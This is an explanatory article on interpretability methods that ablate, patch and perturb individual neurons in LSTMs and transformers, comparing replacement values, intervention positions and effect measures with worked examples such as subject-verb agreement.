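# Ablating and Perturbing Individual Neurons in Sequence Encoders

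## What is a neuron in a sequence encoder, and what does intervening on it test?

A sequence encoder is a neural network that turns a sequence, such as a sentence, into vectors (lists of numbers). Other parts of the network use those numbers to translate the sentence, classify it or predict its next word. A neuron, or unit, is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers run the network on a sentence, run it again with that one activation changed, and compare the results. The change is called an ablation if it is meant to remove whatever information the neuron carried. A perturbation is any change to the activation.

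The reasoning behind these interventions comes from lesion studies, in which neurologists infer what a brain region does from the abilities a patient or an animal loses when it is damaged. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, draw the parallel and add that the first connectionists, in the 1980s, disabled units at random and saw performance decline gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. Such experiments are easier on a network than on a brain, because a researcher can switch off one unit for one sentence and restore it for the next. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the first signs of the current wave of network experiments to 2017 and 2018.

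In the sentence "the boys near the car greet", the verb has to agree with "boys", even though the singular noun "car" comes right before it. A language model that has processed "the boys near the car" should therefore score "greet" above "greets", which it can do only if its vectors still carry some information that "boys" is plural. Does one neuron hold that information, and how could anyone show that it does?

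### From a sentence to vectors

Older word-embedding models gave each word a single fixed vector. Such a vector cannot vary with context, and averaging the vectors of a phrase loses the word order (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). For example, "the boys near the car" and "the car near the boys" have the same average. A sequence encoder also starts with one fixed vector per word, but it then computes vectors that depend on the surrounding words.

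An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, which means that it processes the sentence one word at a time and carries its results forward. It carries two vectors. The cell is its memory, and the hidden state is the part of that memory which it passes on to other layers and to its own next step. Three sets of gates, each gate a number between 0 and 1, control the traffic. For every coordinate of the cell, the forget gate sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate sets how much new material comes in, and the output gate sets how much of the result shows up in the hidden state. So an LSTM could in principle write "plural" into one coordinate at "boys", keep the forget gate open and the input gate shut through "near the car", and bring the value out for the verb. (Whether trained LSTMs do anything so tidy is an empirical matter.)

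A transformer has no such loop. It keeps a separate running vector, the residual stream, for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each layer adds two things to it. In the description that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give of a decoder-only language model, the stream after layer $l$ is

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + \mathrm{attention}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

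Attention brings in information from other positions, so information about "boys" can reach the stream at "car". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's width. After the last layer, a normalisation step and one more matrix turn the stream into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary.

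In a decoder-only model, attention reaches only backwards, so the stream at "car" must already contain the information needed to choose the verb. BERT, a transformer encoder from 2018, attends in both directions. Researchers test agreement in BERT by masking the verb and comparing the model's scores for the two candidates at the masked position.

### Which number counts as the neuron

Researchers use the word "neuron" for different things. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single output dimension of any component, so one layer of BERT base has 768 neurons in its output and one attention head has 64. Mueller and colleagues use the word just as broadly, but concede that it hides differences between locations. Those differences matter a lot when researchers change the neurons' values.

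An LSTM hidden unit is one coordinate of the hidden state. Setting it to zero at "boys" changes what the gates receive at "near", but the cell keeps what it stored, so the information can return to the hidden state one step later. In BERT, "neuron 300 in layer 5" could mean either a coordinate of the layer's output or an MLP neuron, and ablating these are quite different experiments. A coordinate of the 768-dimensional output belongs to the residual stream, so overwriting it replaces a sum that includes contributions from the word's initial vector and every layer so far. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the wider vector inside the feed-forward block, which has 3,072 coordinates in each layer of BERT base. Its activation multiplies one fixed set of output weights, so zeroing it removes one contribution from the residual stream and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

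Researchers also choose where in the sentence to intervene. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) sets a neuron at all tokens at once, and contrasts this with earlier studies that treated each token's neurons separately. Both procedures would detect a neuron that matters only at the token "boys", but only the token-by-token one would show that it matters there.

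### Privileged bases

A 768-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, and the coordinate axes are only one possible basis, so studying individual coordinates needs a reason. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes the coordinate directions special, typically a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. They reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of that kind.

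The nonlinearity ReLU replaces negative coordinates with zero, so its effect on a vector depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Replacing the axes of an MLP's hidden layer with others therefore changes the network. The same is true of an LSTM, because its gates multiply the cell state coordinate by coordinate.

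The residual stream is different, because components read from it and write to it through matrices. Suppose an MLP reads the stream $z$ as $W_{in}z$. If we store $Rz$ instead of $z$, for any rotation $R$, and replace $W_{in}$ with $W_{in}R^{T}$, the MLP receives the same input, because $R^{T}R$ is the identity. If we also adjust every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, the network behaves identically but the stream has different coordinates. By this argument, there is no more reason to study coordinate 300 of the stream than a randomly chosen direction.

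In trained transformers, however, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates had extreme values. The paper measures this effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the features of the input lay along random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured values were far higher, and they fell to almost exactly 3 when the activations were rotated at random. Layer normalisation treats coordinates separately to a small degree, but the outliers persisted after that dependence was removed, so it was not the cause. Models that rotated every vector on its way into and out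 of the stream trained just as well, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3, which shows that the models did not need the special axes.

That left the training procedure as a possible cause, in particular Adam, the standard optimiser, which rescales each weight's update separately. The 2023 paper did not reach a conclusion. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models with different optimisers and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The SGD model was also the worst language model of the set, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But they also built a variant of Adam that tracks its gradient statistics in a rotated basis, and this removed the outliers without reducing performance. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports the same contrast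 between Adam and SGD in a model with 12 million parameters. A trained network can therefore have preferred axes even when its architecture doesn't favour any.

Large values may not mean anything, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates correspond to no feature of the input. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether single coordinates are meaningful. They took 12 language models and matched single residual-stream coordinates with single units of other models, with brain responses and with linguistic properties such as grammaticality. Then they rotated the stream and matched again. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small drop that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. For the linguistic properties, the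 drops ranged from 0.018 to 0.054, and some models showed none. A rotation optimised for matching gave much better matches than the original axes in every comparison.

So a residual coordinate is a slightly better place to look for a linguistic property than a random direction, but much worse than the best available direction. Experiments that ablate a coordinate should probably also ablate some random directions, to check whether the coordinate's effect is unusual. MLP neurons and LSTM units are better candidates, though even there a privileged basis only encourages features to align with the axes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers still disagree about whether neurons are the right unit of analysis.

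### The forward pass as a causal model

McGrath and colleagues treat a network's computation as a structural causal model, a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes by a fixed function. The input sentence comes from outside the model, each activation depends on the input and earlier activations, and the output depends on those. An intervention, written do(a := v), cuts neuron a off from its causes and holds it at v. The network then computes everything after a as usual.

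Let m(x) be some measured quantity on input x, for instance the score of "greet" minus the score of "greets". The total effect of the intervention is the quantity before minus the quantity after:

$$TE = m(x) - m(x \mid do(a := v))$$

In an invented example, the model's margin for "greet" after "the boys near the car" is 3.0, and it falls to 1.0 when a researcher holds the neuron at zero. The total effect is 2.0, so the neuron was raising the margin for the correct, plural verb. If the margin had instead risen to 3.5, the total effect would be −0.5, and the neuron would have been lowering the margin.

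Both the sign and the name vary between papers. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so damage comes out negative. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the order used here but call the result the indirect effect, and keep "total effect" for what happens when the input itself changes. Their usage comes from mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied to single neurons and attention heads. The analysis starts with an edit to the sentence, such as changing "boys" to "boy", which changes the verb the model prefers. To measure how much of that change passes through one neuron, one keeps "boys" in the input and gives that neuron alone the value it would have had with "boy". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the aim of such work as finding a set of neurons that carries the whole effect of the edit. Under either name, the operation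 on the neuron is do(a := v), with a particular choice of v.

McGrath and colleagues point out that the causal graph here is known down to the last parameter, and that anyone can repeat an intervention as often as they like. In medicine or economics, causal inference mostly struggles with unknown causes and with experiments that nobody can run. But the graph doesn't show what each neuron represents. It is about as certain as an empirical fact can be that holding neuron a at v lowered the margin by 2.0 on this sentence, but the claim that the neuron stands for "plural subject" is an interpretation and needs more evidence.

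### Correlation, decoding and use

Before intervening, researchers often look for candidate neurons with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. For example, they might label thousands of sentence beginnings by whether the subject is singular or plural, then train the probe to predict the label from the whole hidden vector or from one neuron. If the probe is linear and uses the whole vector, its weights also give a ranking of the neurons. Sajjad and colleagues warn that a probe may memorise its task instead of revealing what the network has learned. To check for this, researchers usually also train the probe on a randomly initialised network or on a meaningless control task.

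There are three separate claims that one could make about a neuron and the number of the subject:

- The neuron correlates with the property: its activation is higher, on average, when the subject is plural. Over thousands of sentences even a faint tendency of this sort is easy to detect.
- The property can be decoded from the neuron: a probe that sees only this activation recovers the number of the subject in new sentences. A faint correlation is not enough for that. Nor is correlation required, since a neuron that sits near zero for singular subjects and swings far up or far down for plural ones may have no correlation with number at all, and a probe that takes account of the size of the swing will still decode it.
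- The network uses the neuron to choose the verb.

A neuron might track only whether the most recent noun is singular or plural. In most short sentences that noun is the subject, so the neuron correlates with subject number, and a probe can decode subject number from it accurately. But after "the boys near the car" the neuron signals singular, and a model that relied on it would pick "greets" instead of "greet". Experimenters therefore favor sentences with a noun of the other number between the subject and the verb.

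Even a perfect probe leaves the third claim open. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't use it. Following a common philosophical account, they hold that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can be wrong. Probing tests only the first condition. An intervention can test the second, provided the change in behaviour fits the hypothesis and is not just what any disturbance would cause. If holding a supposed number neuron at zero makes the model prefer "banana" to both verbs, the neuron has an effect, but the experiment shows nothing about number.

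### Necessity and sufficiency

The claim that a network uses a neuron is ambiguous. David Lewis's 1973 account of causal dependence, from which Mueller and colleagues start, requires both that the effect would occur if the cause did and that it would not occur if the cause did not. For neurons, these two conditions call for different experiments.

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour. For example, a researcher runs the model on "the boys near the car", removes the neuron's information, and checks whether the model still prefers "greet". If the preference disappears, the neuron was necessary on that sentence, with the rest of the network left as it was. A sufficiency test starts from a sentence where the behaviour is absent. The researcher runs the model on "the boy near the car", gives the neuron the value it takes after "boys", and checks whether the model switches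 from "greets" to "greet". If it does, that value was enough to produce the plural verb in that setting, although the effect also depended on the network downstream of the neuron.

Showing that a neuron is necessary does not show that it is sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose two neurons, p and q, are both 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the network's support for a plural verb is the larger of the two values. Zeroing p after "the boys" changes nothing, because q is still 1, but setting p to 1 after "the boy" raises the support from 0 to 1. Each neuron is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. If the support is instead the smaller of the two values, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient, because zeroing either one after "the boys" removes the support, while setting only one to 1 after "the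 boy" leaves it at 0.

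## What should replace a neuron's activation?

To ablate neuron 300, a researcher must choose a number to replace its activation, because the next matrix multiplication still needs a value at position 300. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero, the seemingly natural choice, as arbitrary because there is no reason to expect that it is a neutral state for the network.

Researchers mostly use one of seven replacements. In the table, $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$, $D$ is a collection of inputs, $\pi(x)$ is a counterfactual version of $x$, $M$ is the network, and $L$ measures how much its output differs from the original.

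| Replacement | Value written in place of $a(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the neuron contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]$ | Does it matter how the activation differs from its average on $D$? |
| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | Does it matter that the activation came from this input and not another? |
| Counterfactual patch | $a(\pi(x))$ | Does the neuron transmit whatever differs between $x$ and $\pi(x)$? |
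| Added noise | $a(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | How exact does the activation have to be? |
| Peak | the most common value of $a$ on $D$ | What if the neuron stayed at its usual value? |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L(M(x \mid do(a := v)),\, M(x))$ | How well could the network do on $D$ without information from this neuron? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a replacement a total ablation if the new value is statistically independent of the input. Added noise does not meet that condition, because a noisy version of a high activation still tends to be high. A counterfactual patch does not meet it either, because the original and counterfactual sentences share most of their words, as in "the boy near the car" and "the boys near the car", so the patched value can still contain information about the original. This is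 useful to a researcher who wants to change only the number of the subject.

These methods don't have standard names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "resample ablation" for the counterfactual patch in the table, so it's worth checking where a paper's replacement values came from.

### One neuron, several answers

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 after plural subjects and 2.4 after singular ones, and the network adds this number to its margin for "greet" over "greets". What does the neuron contribute after "the boys near the car"?

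Zeroing the neuron lowers the margin by 2.6. Replacing its activation with 2.5, its mean over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, lowers the margin by 0.1. Patching in the value from "the boy near the car" lowers it by 0.2. Resampling lowers it by either nothing or 0.2, depending on the draw, and by 0.1 on average. Adding zero-mean noise raises the margin on some runs and lowers it on others, with no effect on average.

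All of these figures are correct, but zeroing mostly measures a constant of about 2.5 that is present in every sentence. After "the boy near the car", the same constant favours the wrong verb, so zeroing the neuron would help the model. The neuron mainly adds a constant bias towards plural verbs, plus a weak signal of grammatical number. A researcher who zeroed it only in plural sentences might well report a powerful plural detector. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the outputs of attention heads in the same way, into a reference mean and a deviation for the particular input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

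The effect of mean ablation depends on which data the mean is taken over. Over plural sentences, this neuron's mean is 2.6, and replacing its activation with that value changes nothing. If the neuron were nearly inactive in ordinary text except before verbs, its mean over web pages might be 0.3, and mean ablation would lower the activation by 2.3, almost as much as zeroing it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over the task's counterfactual inputs, which preserves whatever those inputs have in common.

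What a patch reveals also depends on the input that supplies the new activations. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests which components process the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the prompt tests which ones respond to the language. A neuron that encodes "the answer is a place" has about the same value in all three prompts, so neither patch would detect it. In the agreement example, changing "boys" to "boy" tests number, and changing "boys" to "girls" would be a useful control. If the control patch has just as large an effect, the neuron probably isn't specific to number.

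### The same gap in a language model

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found almost exactly this situation in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons from two layers based on the measured or estimated effect of zeroing them, and intervened on them at the last token of the prompt.

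Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Yavuz also measured all 4,096 subsets of the group and found that the effects were additive, with the sum of the single-neuron effects predicting the subset effects almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.99). On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24%, and when the questions were rephrased, the subsets kept almost the same order of strength. Many researchers would have concluded from these results that they had found a group of neurons for capital cities.

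Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, and the margin barely moved. It changed by 0% with values from questions that had the same correct letter and rose by about 1% with values from questions that had the other letter. Using each neuron's mean over other questions again changed nothing. The activations hardly varied from question to question. A typical neuron in the group deviated by 0.12 from its mean on the other questions, against a typical magnitude of 2.53.

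The earlier checks could not have caught this. A constant signal transfers to new questions because it is constant, and additivity is not evidence of what the neurons encode. The comparison with random neurons showed that these 12 were unusual, but not in what way. The selection step probably contributed too, since ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours those with large constant activations.

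Unlike the invented neuron's constant, that of the 12 neurons can't simply be a push towards "A", because the correct letter varied between questions and the margin fell anyway. The 12 neurons must work through later parts of the network, perhaps by strengthening whichever answer already scores highest. Ten questions and one small model are not much evidence, although Yavuz repeated the selection on the ten new questions and found the same pattern. In a second study, on two-step questions, there was little gap, with values from other questions doing about as much damage as zeros.

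### When zero is the right value

Zeroing was valid in that experiment, because the model's answers do depend on those 12 neurons and only zeroing showed it. Replacing an activation with a typical value leaves a constant signal in place, so it cannot reveal whether the network depends on that signal. Zeroing is therefore the better choice for finding what the network needs in order to answer two-option questions at all. It is also better for pruning, where an engineer wants to delete neurons permanently and needs to know what will break.

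Zero also has a natural meaning for some neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so the rest of the network has often received that value. Li and Janson also cite dropout, a training method that sets activations to zero at random, so later layers are trained to treat a zero as carrying no information. But dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each of them look less important.

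Some other reasons for choosing zero are weaker. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which ablates neurons in models that score chatbot answers, uses zero because mean ablation gave more variable results. But in the invented example, zeroing consistently lowers the plural margin by 2.4 to 2.6, while the effect of mean ablation changes sign between singular and plural sentences, so the steadier effect is less informative about grammatical number. *Thinking Sparks!* also uses zero, partly because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

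If a neuron's mean activation is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same. Even when they differ, they may support the same broad conclusion. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the residual-stream coordinates that responded most to particular grammatical contrasts in seven language models. This did more damage than zeroing random coordinates, and so did mean ablation.

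### Values the network does not normally meet

An ablation can also cause damage that has nothing to do with the neuron's function. Suppose a second, later neuron computes ReLU(2 − a), where a is the activation from the invented example. While a stays between 2.4 and 2.6, the second neuron outputs 0. When a researcher sets a to zero, it outputs 2, and if its output weights favour "banana", the model may rank "banana" above both verbs. The second neuron never activates in normal use, and setting a to 2.5 would have kept its output at 0.

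Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into deletion, which is the loss of the original information, and spoofing, which is the effect of false information in the new value. The "banana" pathway is one kind of spoofing, because it puts the network in a state it was not trained to handle. The other kind can happen with ordinary values. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were removed, the best the classifier could do would be to give each label a probability of 0.5. If a researcher instead patches in the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, rises from log 2 to infinity.

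Keeping each neuron within its usual range does not solve the problem. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds such departures across a wide range of methods, and argues that they can be harmless or pernicious, depending on how the rest of the network responds. If later layers treat the new combination just as they would a natural one, the departure is harmless. Otherwise, a patch may produce the expected answer through a normally dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common this is.

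Unnatural values can also make a component look better than it is. In sufficiency tests, researchers often keep a small circuit intact and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that 33% of a model's predictions survived such a test when the replacement was zero, but only 3% when it was a resampled value. The paper attributes this to the fact that most of what the model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it goes on to predict. Zeroing the rest of the network removes this effect, so the predicted token can score higher than it did in the intact model, and the circuit appears to be responsible.

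### Looking for the least harmful constant

Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion alone. It replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation, meaning a replacement that ignores the input, can give a lower one. If the replacement is random, its average loss is an average of the losses from the constants it can take, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than zero or a resampled value does, so any extra loss from zeroing or resampling must come from the replacement value.

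There is no formula for the constant, so researchers search for it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on held-out data no longer improves. MIB minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss, while Li and Janson minimise the distance from the intact model's predictions. With MIB's loss, a constant could in principle make the model better than the intact one, so the measured damage could be negative.

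Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If their analysis is right, most of the damage researchers had measured with the other three methods came from spoofing.

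They also compared each method's ranking of the components with that of counterfactual patching, and found a rank correlation of 0.59 for zeroing, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as counterfactual patching for the median component, but its average damage over all components was 0.0035 against 0.0296, which suggests that the patch was far more harmful for a few components.

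It is unclear how much of this carries over to single neurons. A head or an MLP block outputs a vector, which can be wrong in many more ways than a single number can. Li and Janson show that the optimal constant is the mean when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error, so the search would gain little for the invented neuron. Optimal ablation also has the same blind spot as the mean, and would presumably show very little effect from ablating Yavuz's 12 neurons. It also requires a separate optimisation for each component, and the best constants depend on which components a researcher ablates together.

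Peak ablation attempts the same thing with less compute. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) suppose that a neuron has a default value when nothing relevant is in the input, and that moving it away from this default adds noise to the residual stream. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and replace its activation with the midpoint of the bin that contains the most values. Their neurons are coordinates inside attention heads, where most activation distributions are symmetric around zero but some have a peak elsewhere, or two peaks.

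They ablated increasing numbers of random neurons. With half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B ablated, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. Resampling lowered it to between 18% and 27%, but the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so half the attention neurons carried information about a different and often nonsensical input. The order was different in RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, where values from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the neurons were ablated.

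Peak ablation improves only slightly on mean ablation, and it is a poor choice for neurons with two peaks. The invented number neuron has one peak at 2.4 and another at 2.6. Peak ablation would set the neuron to whichever value was slightly more common in the data, which would mark every sentence as singular or every sentence as plural.

A researcher can also draw a random replacement from a distribution instead of taking it from another input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this with a normal distribution that has the component's own mean and standard deviation. For this and its other random replacements, the paper draws a value once per component and uses it in both of the conditions it compares, so that the draw cannot create a difference between them. With any of the seven choices, a researcher can also move an activation only part of the way to its replacement, or beyond it.

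### Which token, and which step

In a transformer, the researcher also has to choose which tokens to write the new value at. Writing it at every token hides where the neuron matters and disrupts anything else the neuron does in the prompt. Yavuz intervened only at the last token, so a neuron whose effect came from earlier tokens would have looked irrelevant.

Activations also vary with position, so Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position from 20,000 prompts. But few prompts are long enough to reach the last positions. When only one does, the mean is that prompt's own activation, and substituting it removes nothing. They therefore pool all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They leave the first position unchanged. It holds the same padding token in every input, so its activations carry no information about the sentence, but attention heads may read from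 it when no other token gives a strong signal. Zeroing it would therefore disturb the network without removing any information about the sentence.

Patching needs two inputs whose positions correspond. "The boys near the car" and "the boy near the car" match word for word. "The boy who waved" does not match them, so a value copied from its fourth word would come from a verb instead of an article.

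In a recurrent network, the corresponding choice is whether to change a unit at one step or clamp it, holding it at the chosen value from the first step to the last. For example, an LSTM might have a cell coordinate that starts at 0, becomes 1 at "boys" and stays at 1 until the verb. Setting it to 0 at the first "the" has no effect, because it is already 0. Setting it to 0 at "near" permanently erases the grammatical number, because no later word writes it again. A series of one-step interventions can thus show when the coordinate holds the information, whereas a clamp shows only that the coordinate matters at some point.

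Replacing a hidden unit's value at a single step can be misleading, because the cell may restore the value at the next step. The replacement could then have almost no effect even if the unit matters a great deal. Clamping the unit at every step prevents this, because the stored value never reaches the rest of the network through that unit. But clamping it at its mean brings back the earlier problem. If the unit is high inside a clause and low outside it, its average over all steps may be a value it never takes.

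### Breaking a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

Patching can run in two directions. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the clean sentence and copies in an activation from the corrupted one to see whether the behaviour breaks. This tests whether the neuron is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and copies in a clean activation to see whether the behaviour comes back, which tests whether the neuron is sufficient. Despite the names, neither method needs random noise.

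Noising and denoising agree for the invented neuron. Copying 2.4 into the run on "the boys near the car" lowers the plural margin by 0.2, and copying 2.6 into the run on "the boy near the car" raises it by 0.2. The direction makes no difference because the network adds this neuron's activation to the margin regardless of the other neurons' activations. The results differ when the neuron's effect depends on the rest of the network, as with p and q in the earlier example. Noising misses both neurons when either one is enough to produce the behavior, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate, and denoising misses both when the network needs the two together, an AND gate.

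They also show that denoising can overstate a neuron's role. In their invented circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head does not bring back the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects both words and the head's output. Noising, in contrast, shows that the answer depends on both words, the head and the neuron.

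The way a researcher corrupts the prompt also affects the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" either by adding strong random noise to the landmark's word vectors or by swapping in a similar landmark, such as the Colosseum. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped words. Across the numbers of layers they tried restoring together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

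Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters. On the indirect object task, a head that usually helps by signalling the repeated name appeared to do harm under noise, and its normal attention pattern had largely disappeared. They do not call the results from noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping words gave a sharper peak than noise did. Li and Janson instead corrupted the landmark with an optimal constant. On their factual prompts, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% for any five layers under random noise. For the middle layers, 15 to 23, the average fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Much of the small apparent contribution of these layers may therefore have come from the noise.

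## How is the effect of an intervention measured?

Researchers measure the effect of an ablation by comparing a run of the network with the neuron intact to a run with it ablated. The two runs may differ in every activation downstream of the neuron and in the score of every word in the vocabulary. To say how large the effect was, researchers have to reduce these differences to one number, and the same neuron can look crucial or irrelevant depending on which measure they use.

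### Measures on the output

Suppose a model can continue "the boys near the car" with only three words, "greet", "greets" and "and", to which it gives logits of 4, 1 and 2. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which gives "greet" a probability of 0.84. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before the ablation, $P$, with the distribution after it, $Q$:

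$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The table applies these measures to three invented ablations.

| Run | Logits of "greet", "greets", "and" | Top word | Probability of "greet" | Loss | Margin of "greet" over "greets" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4, 1, 2 | greet | 0.84 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 0 |
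| Number signal weakened | 3, 2, 2 | greet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| "and" promoted | 4, 1, 5 | and | 0.27 | 1.33 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| All logits halved | 2, 0.5, 1 | greet | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model ranks the right word first. Weakening the number signal cuts the margin from 3.0 to 1.0 but leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy changes only when one word overtakes another. Accuracy also depends on which words are compared. If an intervention raises "and" above the right verb, the model is wrong when every word counts but still right on an agreement test that compares only the two verbs.

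All three ablations change probability and loss, but neither measure can be used to tell the ablations apart. The probability of "greet" is about the same after weakening the number signal as after halving all the logits, although halving removes no information about number. Probability also saturates. In a choice between two words, lowering the margin from 10 to 8 reduces the probability of the right word by 0.0003, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces the probability by 0.46. A neuron can therefore look important on hard sentences and useless on easy ones even if it adds the same amount to the margin in both.

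The margin, or logit difference, does not saturate. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it, which is appropriate because the probabilities don't change either. But it doesn't capture the promotion of "and", because it compares only two words. The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether the ablation helped or harmed agreement, and its largest value in the table is for the ablation that had nothing to do with number. For a claim about number, the margin is usually the best of these measures, with the KL divergence as a check on what else changed. Researchers can also count the outputs that keep the right verb but put it in the wrong form.

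### Measures on the representation

Some encoders produce only a vector, and even in a language model a researcher may want to know how an ablation changed the intermediate layers. The simplest measures compare the vectors produced with and without the ablation. Cosine similarity, for example, is the cosine of the angle between them.

Suppose a sentence has the vector (10, 1), where the first coordinate encodes tense and the sign of the second encodes number. If an intervention changes the vector to (10, −1), the cosine similarity between the two is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, which suggests almost no change. But a later component that uses the second coordinate now gets "singular" instead of "plural". The Euclidean distance is 2, only a fifth of the original vector's length, so it also understates the change. Large coordinates dominate both measures, and trained transformers have a few very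 large ones.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares representations over a whole dataset. Let each row of $X$ be the vector for one sentence before the ablation, and each row of $Y$ the vector after it, with the mean of every column subtracted. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\| Y^{T} X \|_F^2}{\| X^{T} X \|_F \, \| Y^{T} Y \|_F}$$

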